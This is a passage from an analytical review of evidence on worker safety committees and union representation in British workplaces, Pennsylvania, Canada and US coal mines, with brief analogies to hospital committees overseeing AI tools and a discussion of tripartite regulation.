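But these comparisons may be unfair to committees. Workers in dangerous factories have more reason to join a union, and in 1990 only unionised workplaces had a legal right to demand a committee. If danger leads to committees, the comparisons will understate any benefit from them. Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for this in the 1998 data. They used average pay and other factors to predict which sites would have a joint arrangement, then related injuries to the prediction instead of the actual arrangement. They found a significant difference, with 26 injuries per 1,000 under joint arrangements and 36 under management alone.

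That is the best result for joint arrangements in the paper, but it is doubtful for two reasons. Both figures are far above the survey's manufacturing average of 16, so at least the levels can't be taken literally. The method also works only if pay has no link to injuries except through the committee. Sidney and Beatrice Webb argued in 1897 that unions make employers pay more for dangerous work, as Litwin (2000) notes in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*. If they do, pay is linked to danger directly, and the correction may be wrong.

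Other researchers who used the 1998 survey got conflicting results. One team found fewer injuries where unions chose the members of a general committee but more where they chose the members of a safety committee, a pattern that is hard to explain as cause and effect. Fenn and Ashby found more reported injuries and illnesses in workplaces with unions and joint arrangements, and attributed this to the arrangements. The higher numbers could reflect fuller reporting rather than more dangerous work, since the TUC lists better reporting of injuries among the benefits of unions. The surveys cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain only the injuries that workplaces reported.

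### What is left of the claim

Nichols and colleagues concluded that health and safety should not be left to management alone, and that the data supported nothing more precise. Even this is generous, given that one result narrowly missed statistical significance, one was null, and one was significant but had implausible levels. The findings also depend heavily on the method. In a footnote, they report applying two models designed for counts of rare events to the 1998 data. Joint arrangements significantly reduced injuries in the simpler model, but in the other, which allows for more variation between sites, the reduction could have been due to chance.

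According to the TUC, the same three researchers found again in 2007 that injury rates were lower in workplaces with union representation, and this time the effect was significant. But the TUC has an interest in the result, and its summary doesn't give the size of the effect. Joint arrangements probably prevented some injuries in British factories, but there is no good reason to think they prevented half.

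The original figure is still in circulation. The TUC repeats it and cites the 2004 replication as further support, without mentioning that the key results disappeared. It also quotes a study from 2000 which found that the share of employees in a union "has a positive and significant association on both injury and illness rates". In statistics a positive association means that the two rise together, so this sentence reports more injuries where more people were union members. (The same study did find that arrangements associated with unions did better than merely informing employees.)

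Some of the other evidence the TUC lists is more useful. A 2008 study of manual workers found that those in unionised workplaces were less likely to die in an accident at work. Deaths are much harder to leave unrecorded than cuts and sprains, so differences in reporting should matter less here. However, unionised workplaces may be safer for reasons other than the union. Litwin's estimate that injury rates are 24% lower where there is a union is weaker evidence. Nichols and colleagues object that it used unconventional statistics on a fraction of the available sites.

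The TUC also describes companies where injuries fell after management and unions began working together on safety. Reportable accidents at the food company Heinz dropped by more than half, and injuries at the chemical firm Hickson and Welch dropped by 70%. But Heinz acted after three prosecutions, and Hickson and Welch after a fire. Companies that start from an unusually bad period tend to improve whatever they do, and a union has little reason to publicise joint campaigns that failed.

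### What makes representatives effective

The surveys recorded whether a committee existed and who chose its members, but not whether anyone listened to it, which is a serious gap. *Safety reps or safety committees*, by the university and college staff union UCU, reports that 90% of the safety representatives who replied to its survey were dissatisfied with how their committees operated. Dissatisfied representatives may have been more likely to reply, but a survey that treats all these committees as equal will probably underestimate how much the good ones help.

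Walters and colleagues therefore asked what makes representation work. They drew six preconditions from earlier research: strong legal direction, effective external inspection, senior managers committed to both safety and participation, competent risk assessment, independent representatives with union support, and regular contact between representatives and their coworkers.

Management's commitment matters because representatives can only persuade. Researchers in Scandinavia noticed that safety committees often operated separately from the managers who made decisions about production. The committees were busy and visible but had little influence over the pace of work or the number of staff, which caused many of the problems. An AI oversight committee in a hospital could easily have the same problem if other people decide which tools to buy and how much time nurses have to check them.

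The need for contact with colleagues is easier to overlook. In case studies from 1990, representatives who seldom talked to the workers they represented complained that those workers did not support them and knew little about hazards. Training can widen this gap, because representatives who become experts may start to see risks differently from their coworkers.

### Five chemical sites

Walters and colleagues tested the preconditions in ten workplaces, five in chemicals and five in construction. They interviewed managers, representatives and workers, and gave workers a questionnaire. All five chemical sites had recognised unions, so the 1977 regulations applied to them. The table covers injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days, in the latest year with figures.

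| Site | Employees | Safety representatives | Injuries | Rate per 1,000 (industry rate) | Workers who thought their representative at least reasonably effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | One, shut out of consultation | 3 | 25.9 (7.4) | 50% |
| 2 | 47 | One, on long-term sick leave | 0 | 0 (7.4) | 85% |
| 3 | 784 | More than 30 from unions, 4 others | 1 | 1.3 (7.4) | 86% |
| 4 | 451 | 8 | 10 | 22.2 (6.6) | 62% |
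| 5 | 268 | 10 | 1 | 3.6 (6.6) | 85% |

Site 3 came closest to meeting all the preconditions. The site director chaired the main safety committee, and heads of department had to report their accidents and overdue repairs to it in front of senior union representatives. At site 1, management denied the representative the legal right to inspect the workplace, meet members or attend union training. The safety manager worked from another site roughly 100 miles away, visited about once a fortnight and did the inspections alone.

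Walters and colleagues see a clear relationship between consultative management and safety in these cases. The workers' answers support this, but the injury figures are weaker evidence than they look. At the industry's rate, site 1 would have had about one injury a year, so its three may have been due to chance. Site 4 barred workers from weekend overtime after sick leave unless an industrial injury had caused the leave, which gave them a reason to report every work injury and perhaps to attribute a few other injuries to work. At site 2, several people doubted the record of no injuries.

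Site 5 is the most informative because it changed over time. It had seven such injuries in 1996/97 and one in 2002/03. People there gave much of the credit to a new managing director and the safety manager he had appointed. The representatives still complained that they had too little time for their duties, and they took no part in risk assessments or formal inspections. So most of the improvement may have come from better management rather than from the representatives.

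### Five construction sites

Construction is a harder test because the 1977 regulations were designed for a stable workforce with one employer, while a building site may have many employers and workers who stay only briefly. Only one of the five construction cases had a union safety representative appointed under the regulations, a convenor who did the job full-time for the whole site with the main contractor's agreement. In another, a regional union organiser took on much the same role. The other three had no union.

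Walters and colleagues report that workers in the two unionised cases had better experiences of consultation, training and safety management, and saw their representative as independent of management. But manual workers in one of those cases, a subcontracting firm, were the least likely of all five groups to know whether management had a safety policy, assessed risks or recorded accidents.

The type of employer seems to have mattered at least as much as the union. Across the five cases, 26% of the main employers' manual workers had received no safety training in the past year, compared with 41% of subcontractors' workers and 65% of agency workers. Hospitals that rely on agency nurses would face the same gap in training with any rule their permanent staff had helped to write.

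Most of the ten workplaces lacked the preconditions, even though Walters and colleagues thought they had probably picked some of the better workplaces in both industries. Regulators had rarely, if ever, enforced the duty to consult, and the TUC knows of no employer prosecuted for breaching it. A right to be consulted can therefore exist for decades while few people are able to use it.

The preconditions also make it harder to tell how much the representatives contribute. As Walters and colleagues point out, most of these preconditions are good safety management that the law already requires. A factory with committed managers, competent risk assessment and regular inspection should have fewer injuries even without safety representatives.

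## Safety committees in Pennsylvania and Canada

Pennsylvania has better data than the British surveys on whether safety committees have any effect. Since 1994, the state's employers have been able to get an insurance discount for having a certified safety committee of workers and managers. Auditors have checked whether some of these committees follow the rules, so researchers could compare firms that only held the certificate with firms that met its requirements.

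### What earns the discount

Pennsylvania employers with a certified safety committee get 5% off their premium for workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injured employees' treatment and lost wages. Most employers in the state must buy this insurance. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Credit Program* cites a 1993 state law as the basis for the discount. The law required the Department of Labor and Industry to draw up criteria for certifying committees.

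The Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry's *State-Certified Workplace Safety Committee Program* lists the main criteria for certification. A committee must have at least two members each from management and the workforce, have operated for six months and meet monthly with a quorum. Every year a qualified trainer must teach all members about substance abuse and how to run a committee, spot hazards and investigate accidents. The firm must keep agendas, attendance lists and minutes for five years. The Pennsylvania Code's *Committee formation and membership* lets a firm with several workplaces set up one central committee, so members may never have worked at some of the sites they cover.

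The Pennsylvania Code's *Committee responsibilities* gives the committee a consultative role, which is to inspect workplaces, record hazards in writing and propose to the employer how to correct them.

A certificate is also easy to keep. The employer renews it by attesting that the committee still meets the criteria, and the state offers a one-hour webinar that satisfies the training requirement. The department reports more than 13,450 certified committees since 1994 and $943 million in savings for employers, but neither figure measures safety.

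### Joining and complying

*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010), an evaluation from the American research institute RAND, looked at injuries. It combined unemployment insurance data from 1996 to 2006, workers' compensation data from 1998 to 2005 and audits of the committees from 1999 to 2007.

The firms that joined were larger than those that did not, had higher injury rates, worked in riskier industries and were less likely to have a union. Comparing them with the average non-participant would therefore be misleading. It might overstate the programme's effect, since firms that join after an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway.

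To deal with this, the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated from each firm's characteristics how likely it was to join, then compared participants with non-participants that had been about equally likely to join. The method can't adjust for anything missing from the data, such as how much managers care about safety.

Injury rates at participating firms did not fall more than at the matched firms. But among the audited participants, rates fell more at firms with good compliance than at firms with poor compliance, and injuries fell at firms that trained their committee members as required. Liu and colleagues attribute the overall result to non-compliance, which was "so widespread that no overall impact of the program could be detected".

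This could happen if, to use invented numbers, a working committee prevented 15% of injuries but only a fifth of certified firms had one. Certified firms as a group would then have just 3% fewer injuries, which is easy to miss among ordinary year-to-year variation.

An earlier working paper with the same title, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), concludes that the programme probably does prevent injuries where firms implement it. That is plausible, but it rests on the weaker of the two comparisons. Firms chose whether to comply, and a firm that trains its committee on time probably also repairs its machines on time. If the training was as short then as the state's webinar is now, the course itself probably prevented few injuries and may mostly have identified the firms that took safety seriously.

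### A discount of 5% and a debit of 2%

The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau, a nonprofit that collects insurance data, has studied whether participants deserve their discount. Its *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) covers 2006 to 2022. Participants held only 2 to 3% of the eligible policies but paid roughly 20% of the premium, because they were mostly large employers.

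It makes sense that participants are large firms, since the discount grows with the premium. The average participant's premium was $94,500, so the discount saved it about $4,700 a year. At the average premium for all eligible policies, $11,100, the saving would be about $555, which would hardly cover the cost of monthly meetings of at least four people. A large firm gets the same discount even if its committee only keeps minutes and finds no hazards.

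The bureau compares participants' loss ratio, the cost of claims divided by the premium, with that of other firms. It then calculates an "indicated" credit or debit, the discount or surcharge that would have made the two ratios equal. For example, a participant whose premium was 100 before the 5% discount paid 95. To match the loss ratio of non-participants, it would have had to pay a small surcharge instead, for a premium of 102 on average over the 17 years and 104 in 2022.

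The yearly figures vary widely around the average. Those up to 2021 come from the previous edition, the Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *2024 Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program Analysis of Experience* (2024).

| Year | Premium participants paid | Premium that would have matched other firms' losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 95 | 90 |
| 2010 | 95 | 98 |
| 2014 | 95 | 100 |
| 2018 | 95 | 122 |
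| 2022 | 95 | 104 |

In 2006 and 2007, participants had earned a bigger discount than they got. Every year since 2015 has ended in a debit, though 2020's was close to zero.

Firms chose to join, and Liu and colleagues found that more dangerous firms were more likely to do so, so these figures don't show that committees cause injuries. Insurers adjust each employer's premium to its own record of claims, which partly accounts for this difference. But the adjustment could also hide a lasting improvement. If a committee permanently halved a firm's injuries, the firm's premium would fall over the following years, and its loss ratio would drift back towards where it started.

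Loss ratios also measure money rather than injuries. Between 2017 and 2018, the number of claims at participating firms fell slightly, from 42,492 to 41,758, but the indicated debit rose from 2% to 22%, mainly because the average claim cost 27% more. A few very serious injuries or more expensive treatment could raise the average that much.

Counting claims instead does not settle the matter. From 2006 to 2021, participants filed 44% more claims per dollar of premium than other firms, but their average claim cost 29% less. Most of the extra claims were for medical treatment alone, and claims that included payments such as lost wages were only 11% more frequent. Participants may look more dangerous than they are, either because committees encourage workers to report minor injuries or because small firms pay for minor treatment themselves instead of filing a claim.

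The bureau adds that insurers adjust premiums in many other ways, so participants did not necessarily pay too little. Still, its figures provide no evidence that certified firms' claims will cost 5% less.

### Compulsory committees in Canada

Most sizeable Canadian firms must have a safety committee, which removes much of the selection problem. Bernard (1995), in *Canada*, traces the requirement to a law that Saskatchewan passed in 1972. By the early 1990s, nine of the country's thirteen jurisdictions had similar requirements. The usual threshold was 20 employees, and workers and managers had equal numbers of seats.

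In most places these committees could only advise. In Quebec, they chose workers' protective equipment, which the employer then had to buy, and either side could take a deadlock to a provincial agency for a binding decision.

Unions in Ontario nearly won a stronger power in 1990. Early drafts of a bill let specially trained worker members stop dangerous work on their own authority. Business groups objected, and the final law normally required a trained worker member and a trained management member to agree before work stopped. If they disagreed, work went on and someone called an inspector, though individual workers kept their right to refuse dangerous tasks. The law also required employers to answer a committee's recommendations in writing within 21 days, a duty that Ferdosi (2026), in *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19*, describes as still in force.

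The two sides then fought over how long the training should last. Employers' representatives on the provincial agency in charge thought one week was enough, and the unions insisted on at least three. A majority settled on one to three weeks, depending on the industry, plus a few days of practical work. Five of the nine employer representatives resigned over the decision. Even the employers' proposal was far longer than Pennsylvania's one-hour webinar. Both sides evidently thought that training would affect what committee members could do.

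### Accidents in Ontario before and after the law

Ontario first made safety committees compulsory under Bill 70, which took effect in late 1979. *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) examined whether lost-time accidents, those that keep someone off work, became less common afterwards.

*The Effectiveness of Occupational Health & Safety Management Systems*, a review from Canada's Institute for Work & Health, describes how the researchers used yearly compensation records from 1976 to 1989 for 436 manufacturing workplaces and 201 retail ones. Retail workplaces did not have to form committees, so they served as a rough control group. Anything that changed accident rates across the province should have affected them too.

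The researchers allowed for employment, industry, union status and the upward trend in both sectors. After the law, manufacturing had about 18% fewer lost-time accidents than these factors would predict. Retail showed no significant change. The effect in manufacturing grew from 1980 to 1982, as expected if committees needed time to learn their job.

The more important finding is that accident rates fell significantly where both management and labour had some sympathy for running health and safety jointly. Compulsory committees seem to have had little effect where either side resisted.

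This is stronger evidence than the British surveys, because it follows workplaces over time, and because the law rather than the employer decided when committees became compulsory. But Bill 70 changed several rules at once, so the 18% is an estimate of the whole law's effect. Canada also went into a deep recession in 1981. Factories hire fewer inexperienced workers in a recession, and these workers tend to have more accidents. Shops are a poor guide to how a recession affects factories. The Institute's reviewers add that changes in how workers' compensation was administered may have affected the number of claims.

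Accidents fell where both sides were willing and hardly at all where one of them resisted, a difference that a recession or a change in paperwork would not easily explain. However, willing workplaces may also have had better managers, so the study gives good reason to think that committees can help but weaker evidence of how much.

### Committees on paper

In 1986 an official advisory council published a survey of more than 3,000 Ontario workplaces, which Bernard summarises. Of the workplaces that had to have a committee, 93% had one. Only about 22% of those with a committee fully complied with the law, though most firms met most of the requirements. Some of the failures were serious. In about a third of committees, management had appointed the worker members or chosen them from volunteers. In non-union workplaces, 38% of committees never reported to a meeting of the workers they represented,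 compared with 17.5% in unionised ones. The council warned that a committee without proper training and support leads "not to self-regulation, but rather self-deception".

More than half of both the manager and worker members gave their committee good marks for improving safety. But Bernard describes "company capture", in which management uses the meetings to justify its practices and explain why workers' fears are unfounded. This could leave members satisfied with a useless committee. In one Saskatchewan study, worker members came to "understand" the firm's financial limits. Robert Sass, a critic of the system, suspects that when a committee "matures" and has fewer disputes, the company may simply have won it over. An AI oversight committee could fail in the same way, and a survey of its members might not reveal it.

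Advice can still work if the employer is open to it. Joint committees at Bell Canada found in studies that monitoring individual employees' performance caused harmful stress. The worker members then persuaded the company to stop the monitoring, which the union had failed to achieve through ordinary bargaining.

An older American study suggests that the features easiest to inspect, such as whether a committee exists, are not the ones that matter. For *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees*, Boden, Hall and colleagues (1984) surveyed 127 manufacturing firms in Massachusetts and found virtually no link between having a joint committee and the number of either complaints to the federal safety agency or serious violations cited by its inspectors.

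They then interviewed managers and union members at 13 unionised firms with committees. Firms whose committee members rated their committee as effective had fewer complaints and fewer serious violations. Committee members gave higher ratings where management was committed to safety, the committee regularly reviewed more kinds of information and meetings were lively. Ratings were not clearly related to how often the committee met, how many members it had, how it chose them or whether it used an agenda.

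Pennsylvania requires several of those formal features for its certificate. But a study of 13 firms can easily miss a real relationship, and people at a safe firm may wrongly credit the committee for that safety. Fewer complaints could also mean that workers trust the committee to solve problems, or that they have given up complaining.

A law requiring safety committees can achieve little by itself. British Columbia had required them since 1977, yet in 1998 its health care workers had an injury rate 54% above the average for all workers (Ostry and Yassi, 2004, *The Design and Evaluation of a Joint Health and Safety Committee Education Programme*). In 2000 an agency run jointly by health care unions and employers gave 1,206 committee members a one-day workshop, which both sides of each committee attended together.

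Interviewers later asked 617 participants to compare the six months before the workshop with the six months after it. The share who felt they had a good grasp of the committee's role rose from 23% to 73%, and the share who rated their committee highly at identifying hazards rose from 32% to 72%. These figures are probably too favourable, because people were recalling events from many months earlier and the survey excluded those who had left their committees. Committees met as often as before, and the share that made recommendations about hazards stayed at about 90%. The committees dealt with injuries to staff, not to patients.

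### Conditions for a working committee

In *Effectiveness of joint health and safety committees*, Yassi, Lockhart and colleagues (2013) did a "realist" review of 31 studies. A realist review is meant to explain how and under what circumstances a measure produces its results, instead of calculating one average effect. They also consulted experts from government, employers and unions.

They identified several conditions for an effective committee. It needs a suitable mix of members with adequate information, education and training, and senior managers have to be committed to it. Above all, it needs a clear, broad mandate and enough power to carry it out, which can come from legislation, a union or both. These conditions closely resemble the British preconditions for effective safety representatives.

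The emphasis on power fits other Canadian research. *Making participation work in the new economy*, a study of worker representatives in Ontario, observes that management makes the final decisions and that representatives mostly have to rely on persuasion. A survey of 312 Ontario manufacturers, *Organizational practices and workplace health and safety*, found lower rates of lost-time injuries where workers were more involved in decisions. It compared firms at a single point in time, so good management may explain both the involvement and the lower injury rates.

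Yassi and colleagues acknowledge that the studies contain few details on how to meet these conditions. A hospital setting up a committee on AI would learn from the review that members need information and power, but not how many hours of training to give them or which decisions to let them block. The reviewers call for intervention research, in which researchers would change how committees work and measure the results.

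## Union and non-union coal mines in the United States

The safety committees in Pennsylvania and most of those in Canada could only advise. In a unionised American coal mine, the committee can order everyone out of a dangerous area, and the company has to comply. Mines also keep unusually detailed records of injuries and deaths, so researchers can check whether workers with this much power are safer.

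### What the union adds

The United Mine Workers of America's *2025 Coal Wage Agreement* sets out the committee's powers. Together with a contract at another company, it covers more than 2,000 union members, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Cumberland mine workers OK five year deal with Iron Senergy*. The union's local branch picks the committee from miners who work at the mine and have suitable experience or training. Committee members may inspect any part of the mine, and the company pays them to do so at least every two months. Management must also meet with them monthly.

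If the committee finds a hazard, it normally reports it and makes recommendations. But if it believes there is an "imminent danger" and recommends a withdrawal, the company must remove all employees from the area immediately. Federal law defines that term, in the text that MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health Deskbook* reproduces, as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can put it right. (MSHA is the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator.)

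The committee has less say over written rules. The company must show it any new safety rule at least ten days before the rule takes effect and discuss it with the members. If they still think the rule is unreasonable or unsafe, they can file a grievance, which an outside arbitrator may end up deciding. This is stronger than ordinary consultation, because the company doesn't always have the last word. But the contract's safety article doesn't require the company to wait for the outcome. The committee can also comment on the plans for roof support, ventilation and dust control that the company has to submit for approval.

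Some rights that people associate with the union belong to every miner. The U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* requires federal inspectors to examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and lets a representative of the miners go with them without losing pay. A representative can also demand an immediate inspection without the company learning who asked for it. Where miners have no representative, any miner can make the same demand, and inspectors must consult some of the miners. A decision of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes under the mining law, quotes another section that forbids companies to dismiss or penalise a miner for a safety complaint.

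The union provides people who are ready to use these legal rights. In the early 1980s, union mines were more likely than non-union mines to have named a representative.

### Three men stop the coal trains

A dispute at Consolidation Coal's Humphrey No. 7 mine showed that the power to clear an area has limits. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *James H. Harmon v. Consolidation Coal Co* (1987) records the testimony of James Harmon, a committee member. In December 1984 a derailment damaged four of the arches that supported the roof above a haulage track. Harmon asked managers three times to keep trains out until workers had secured the roof, but the managers sent one through anyway.

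On a later shift, the committee's chairman looked at the arches and agreed with Harmon. The chairman asked a company escort to close the track, but the escort said he lacked the authority and later told the chairman to put the demand in writing. The chairman, Harmon and a third member signed a note, but the escort still declined to call the dispatcher. The chairman then made the call, and the dispatcher stopped the traffic. Harmon estimated that the repairs took an hour and a half.

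Two days later the company removed all three from the committee. The contract allows this if members close an area "arbitrarily and capriciously", and an arbitrator upheld the removal. The federal regulator and a state board rejected the men's discrimination complaints. The contract forbids companies to suspend or dismiss committee members from their jobs for their official actions, so the men risked only their committee seats.

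This is a sensible way to stop operators from abusing a veto. The committee can act at once, and an outsider judges afterwards whether it had good reason. But members who remember such a case may hesitate when they are unsure, even though an unnecessary closure usually does much less damage than a roof fall.

### How a safer mine can look more dangerous

Before comparing union and non-union mines, it helps to see how badly injury counts can mislead when some workplaces report more fully than others, as may have happened in the British surveys. Suppose two mines each employ 1,000 people, and the union mine really is 20% safer:

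| Invented figures | Union mine | Non-union mine |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries, all reported | 20 | 25 |
| Minor injuries that happen | 60 | 75 |
| Share of minor injuries reported | 90% | 40% |
| Minor injuries on record | 54 | 30 |
| All injuries on record | 74 | 55 |

The union mine reports about a third more injuries. Its miners may report more because they fear their employer less, or because the union helps them claim compensation. Serious injuries are the right basis for comparing the mines' safety, because they can't be hidden at either mine. Comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that the union had made the mine more dangerous.

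In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) used this idea to study American underground bituminous coal mines between 1993 and 2010. She combined the injury reports that mines file with MSHA with Department of Energy data on which mines had a union. The sample contained 2,645 mines, nearly all in Kentucky, Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Virginia. The unionised share fell from 18.4% to 8.9% over the period.

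On average, union mines were more than three times as large as non-union mines and ten years older. Of the union mines, 31% used longwall machines, which shear coal from a long face, compared with 4% of non-union mines. Morantz's statistical models adjusted for these differences and for productivity, district, the size of the parent company, and the mine's recent injuries and penalties. Some models also used confidential data on geology, such as the thickness of the coal.

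She then compared four measures, ordered from the injuries that are easiest to leave unreported to the hardest. With a physician's help, she defined "traumatic" injuries as those with a sudden cause and visible effects, such as fractures, amputations, burns and cuts, along with all deaths. Non-traumatic injuries include strains that build up over time, and it is often debatable whether work caused them. The rates below are simple averages, and the last column shows the difference after adjustment in Morantz's main model.

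| Per 1,000 full-time workers a year | Union mines | Non-union mines | Adjusted difference at union mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | 95 | 71 | 35% more |
| All injuries | 131 | 111 | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries | 36 | 40 | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 0.3 | 1.1 | 65% fewer |

Union mines compare better with non-union mines on injuries that are harder to hide, which is what Morantz predicted would happen if non-union mines left more injuries unreported. Allowing for chance, the reduction in traumatic injuries was between 14 and 32%, and the reduction in deaths was between 29 and 83%. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 in 18 years. Deaths also come in clusters, as when an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010.

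The figures also allow a rough estimate of how large the reporting gap could be. If unions reduced non-traumatic injuries by the same 24% as traumatic ones, a non-traumatic injury must have been nearly 1.8 times as likely to be recorded at a union mine as at a non-union mine. This estimate is probably too high. A committee that inspects roofs and machines may prevent crushed hands without preventing bad backs, and union miners were older, so they may have had more strains. Some union miners may also have exaggerated their claims.

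A hospital that gives nurses a say in an AI oversight rule would likewise need to count an outcome that doesn't depend on nurses' willingness to report it, such as deaths from sepsis.

### Why earlier studies found no benefit

Studies of the 1970s and early 1980s mostly found more injuries at union mines, or no difference. Reporting bias accounts for some of this. Mines reported injuries very poorly before 1978, and most researchers counted injuries of all kinds. One of the larger studies, sponsored by the National Research Council, used data from 1978 to 1980. It found more disabling injuries at union mines, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used a measure less prone to reporting bias. Union mines also appeared to have fewer deaths, but that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for mine size.

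Some of these studies were also narrow. The first study to concentrate on unions, published by Appleton and Baker in 1984, covered 213 mines in parts of Kentucky and Virginia in a single year. But when Morantz applied a method like theirs to her own data, the results were similar to those of her main models. So the older method was probably not the main problem, and unions may really have done little for safety in the 1970s.

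Her own results fit this. Between 1993 and 1998, union mines had only 8% fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, a difference that could have been due to chance. From 1999 on, they had over 30% fewer.

The committees' formal powers can't explain the change. The 1984 contract in the Harmon case already let the committee clear an area, and the 2011 contract between the union and the employers' association uses nearly the same words (UMWA and BCOA, 2011). Morantz thinks the most likely explanation is that the union needed time to train people to use their powers. Bituminous mines had 414 strikes in 1978 alone, which left little room for cooperation on safety. After a change of leadership in 1982, the union put more money into training committee members, and by the early 1990s it had set up local programmes.

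Much of this account comes from union officials, who have a stake in it. But it matches the Canadian and British findings that having a committee matters less than giving its members training, support and managers who listen. It also suggests that a hospital should not expect much from a new AI oversight committee in its first year.

Unions may have made mines safer in earlier periods too. *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement* (Morantz, 2011) summarises a study of the years from 1897 to 1929, which found that unions reduced deaths in mines by at least 20%.

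### Could selection explain the result?

Most researchers expect that danger leads miners to organise, in which case the comparison understates what unions achieve. But companies that neglect safety may also be the best at keeping unions out. Mines with unions would then have been safer anyway, and the comparison would overstate the unions' effect. Morantz mentions this possibility and knows of no study that confirms it.

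She also had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine. National surveys suggest the typical union miner was 51 in 2010 and the typical non-union miner about 45. Union officials and others in the industry told her that union miners were also more experienced, and experience could prevent accidents whether or not a mine has a committee.

Following mines that gained or lost a union helps account for hidden differences between mines. In the 164 such mines that Morantz could analyse, traumatic injuries were about 10% lower in the union years, but this could be chance, and the difference disappeared in the models with confidential data. Deaths were 62% lower, a statistically significant difference. Morantz gives these findings little weight because more than half of the mines went through a major upheaval around the time of the change, such as a new owner or a collapse in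 production. That is fair, but it means that the comparison best suited to rule out selection does not support the result for injuries.

The analysis included 294 union mines in the period up to 1998 but only 65 in the period from 2005. If badly run union mines closed first, the remaining ones would look safer even if the union had changed nothing. This could explain why the benefit appeared so late.

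A cleaner test would compare workplaces where the union narrowly won a recognition vote with those where it narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. Sojourner and Yang (2014) use that design to study how unions affect the enforcement of workplace safety law. It would be harder to use for mine deaths, because deaths are rare and few mines change union status.

Unions probably prevented some deaths and serious injuries in large mines after the late 1990s. In the largest quarter of mines, traumatic injuries were 30% lower with a union, while in the smaller half there was no clear difference. It is less certain how much of this came from the committee, because a union also brings different pay, seniority rules and protection from dismissal. Still, the pattern by size fits the idea that committees matter, because a union mine in the smallest quarter had about 16 full-time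 workers, too few to spare several for inspections.

### The argument for a third party

Unions might also make mines safer by monitoring the regulator. This is one form of tripartism, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) proposed in *Tripartism* as a remedy for regulatory capture.

They argue that regulation works best when the regulator and the firm cooperate, so that the firm fixes problems willingly and the regulator does not punish every technicality. Cooperation grows when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and inspectors have some discretion. But those conditions also allow inspectors to become too friendly with the firm, or corrupt. To guard against this, a regulator can rotate its inspectors, limit their discretion or make them cover several industries, but these measures destroy the trust that cooperation needs.

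Ayres and Braithwaite use a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides both end up worse off when each does what is best for itself. The scores below are invented, with the firm's first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades the rules | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by evading, no matter what the regulator does, and the regulator does better by being strict. Each ends up with 2, although both could have had 4. If they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other next time, and cooperation can last as long as both care enough about the future. With these scores, each must value the next meeting more than a third as much as the current one.

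A captured regulator gives some weight to the firm's score. Suppose it gives 30% weight to the firm's score and 70% to its own. If the firm complies, flexibility is now worth 4 to the regulator and strictness only 3.5 (70% of 5), so the regulator stays flexible. If the firm evades, strictness is worth 2 and flexibility 1.5 (30% of 5), so the regulator still punishes. The firm can therefore comply without fear of being punished for technicalities, and both sides get 4 even if they never meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture, and it is why they consider some capture desirable.

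If the weight rises to 50%, the regulator no longer punishes evasion, because flexibility is worth 2.5 to it and strictness is still worth only 2. The firm evades and gets 5, while the regulator and the public it represents get nothing. With these scores, capture helps when the weight is between 20% and 40% and does harm above 40%. In a mine, helpful capture might mean an inspector gives a cooperative company a few more days to repair a minor fault. It becomes harmful when the inspector stops asking whether the company made the repair.

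An outsider is supposed to prevent the regulator from making harmful concessions to the firm while allowing helpful ones. Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. The group could then see which concessions the regulator made and act if they went too far.

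The firm can capture the third party as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that other groups should be able to compete for the third party's place, so that a firm cannot gain much by winning over one of them. They give the example of an Australian consumer federation that could sit on only about 50 product-standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew that it might still turn up.

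Someone also has to decide which group gets the seat. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss choosing it by election or giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group. Both ideas seem too cumbersome for a single industry, let alone a single hospital.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that the whole approach is unlikely to make regulation serve the public better, because interest groups have more subtle ways of getting what they want than it allows for. Braithwaite still argues that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Both positions are hard to judge in the abstract. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves called their case purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds.

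### Tripartism in the mines

Coal mines are a useful case because the union has much of what the theory requires. The company must give the committee a monthly list of reported accidents, and the miners' representative can attend the meetings before and after an inspection. The union cannot prosecute the company as the regulator can, but a miner can pursue a discrimination case on their own, as Harmon did after MSHA found no violation.

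Miners also have some choice about who looks out for their safety. A court ruling published on Justia confirms that they can choose a representative who does not work for the company, and that any miner can call in an inspector if there is no representative.

If tripartism works, regulators should be tougher where there is a union. Morantz's 2011 study found that from 1995 to 2009, union mines received more frequent, longer and more intensive inspections, and higher average fines for nontrivial violations. This fits the theory, although inspectors may have had other reasons to spend more time at union mines.

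But tougher enforcement does not seem to be the main reason union mines were safer. The gap in enforcement shrank sharply as mines got larger, while the gap in serious injuries was widest in large mines. An earlier study also found stricter enforcement at union mines in the early 1980s, soon after the period when researchers saw no safety benefit. The union probably did more good through its own inspections and training than by watching the inspectors.

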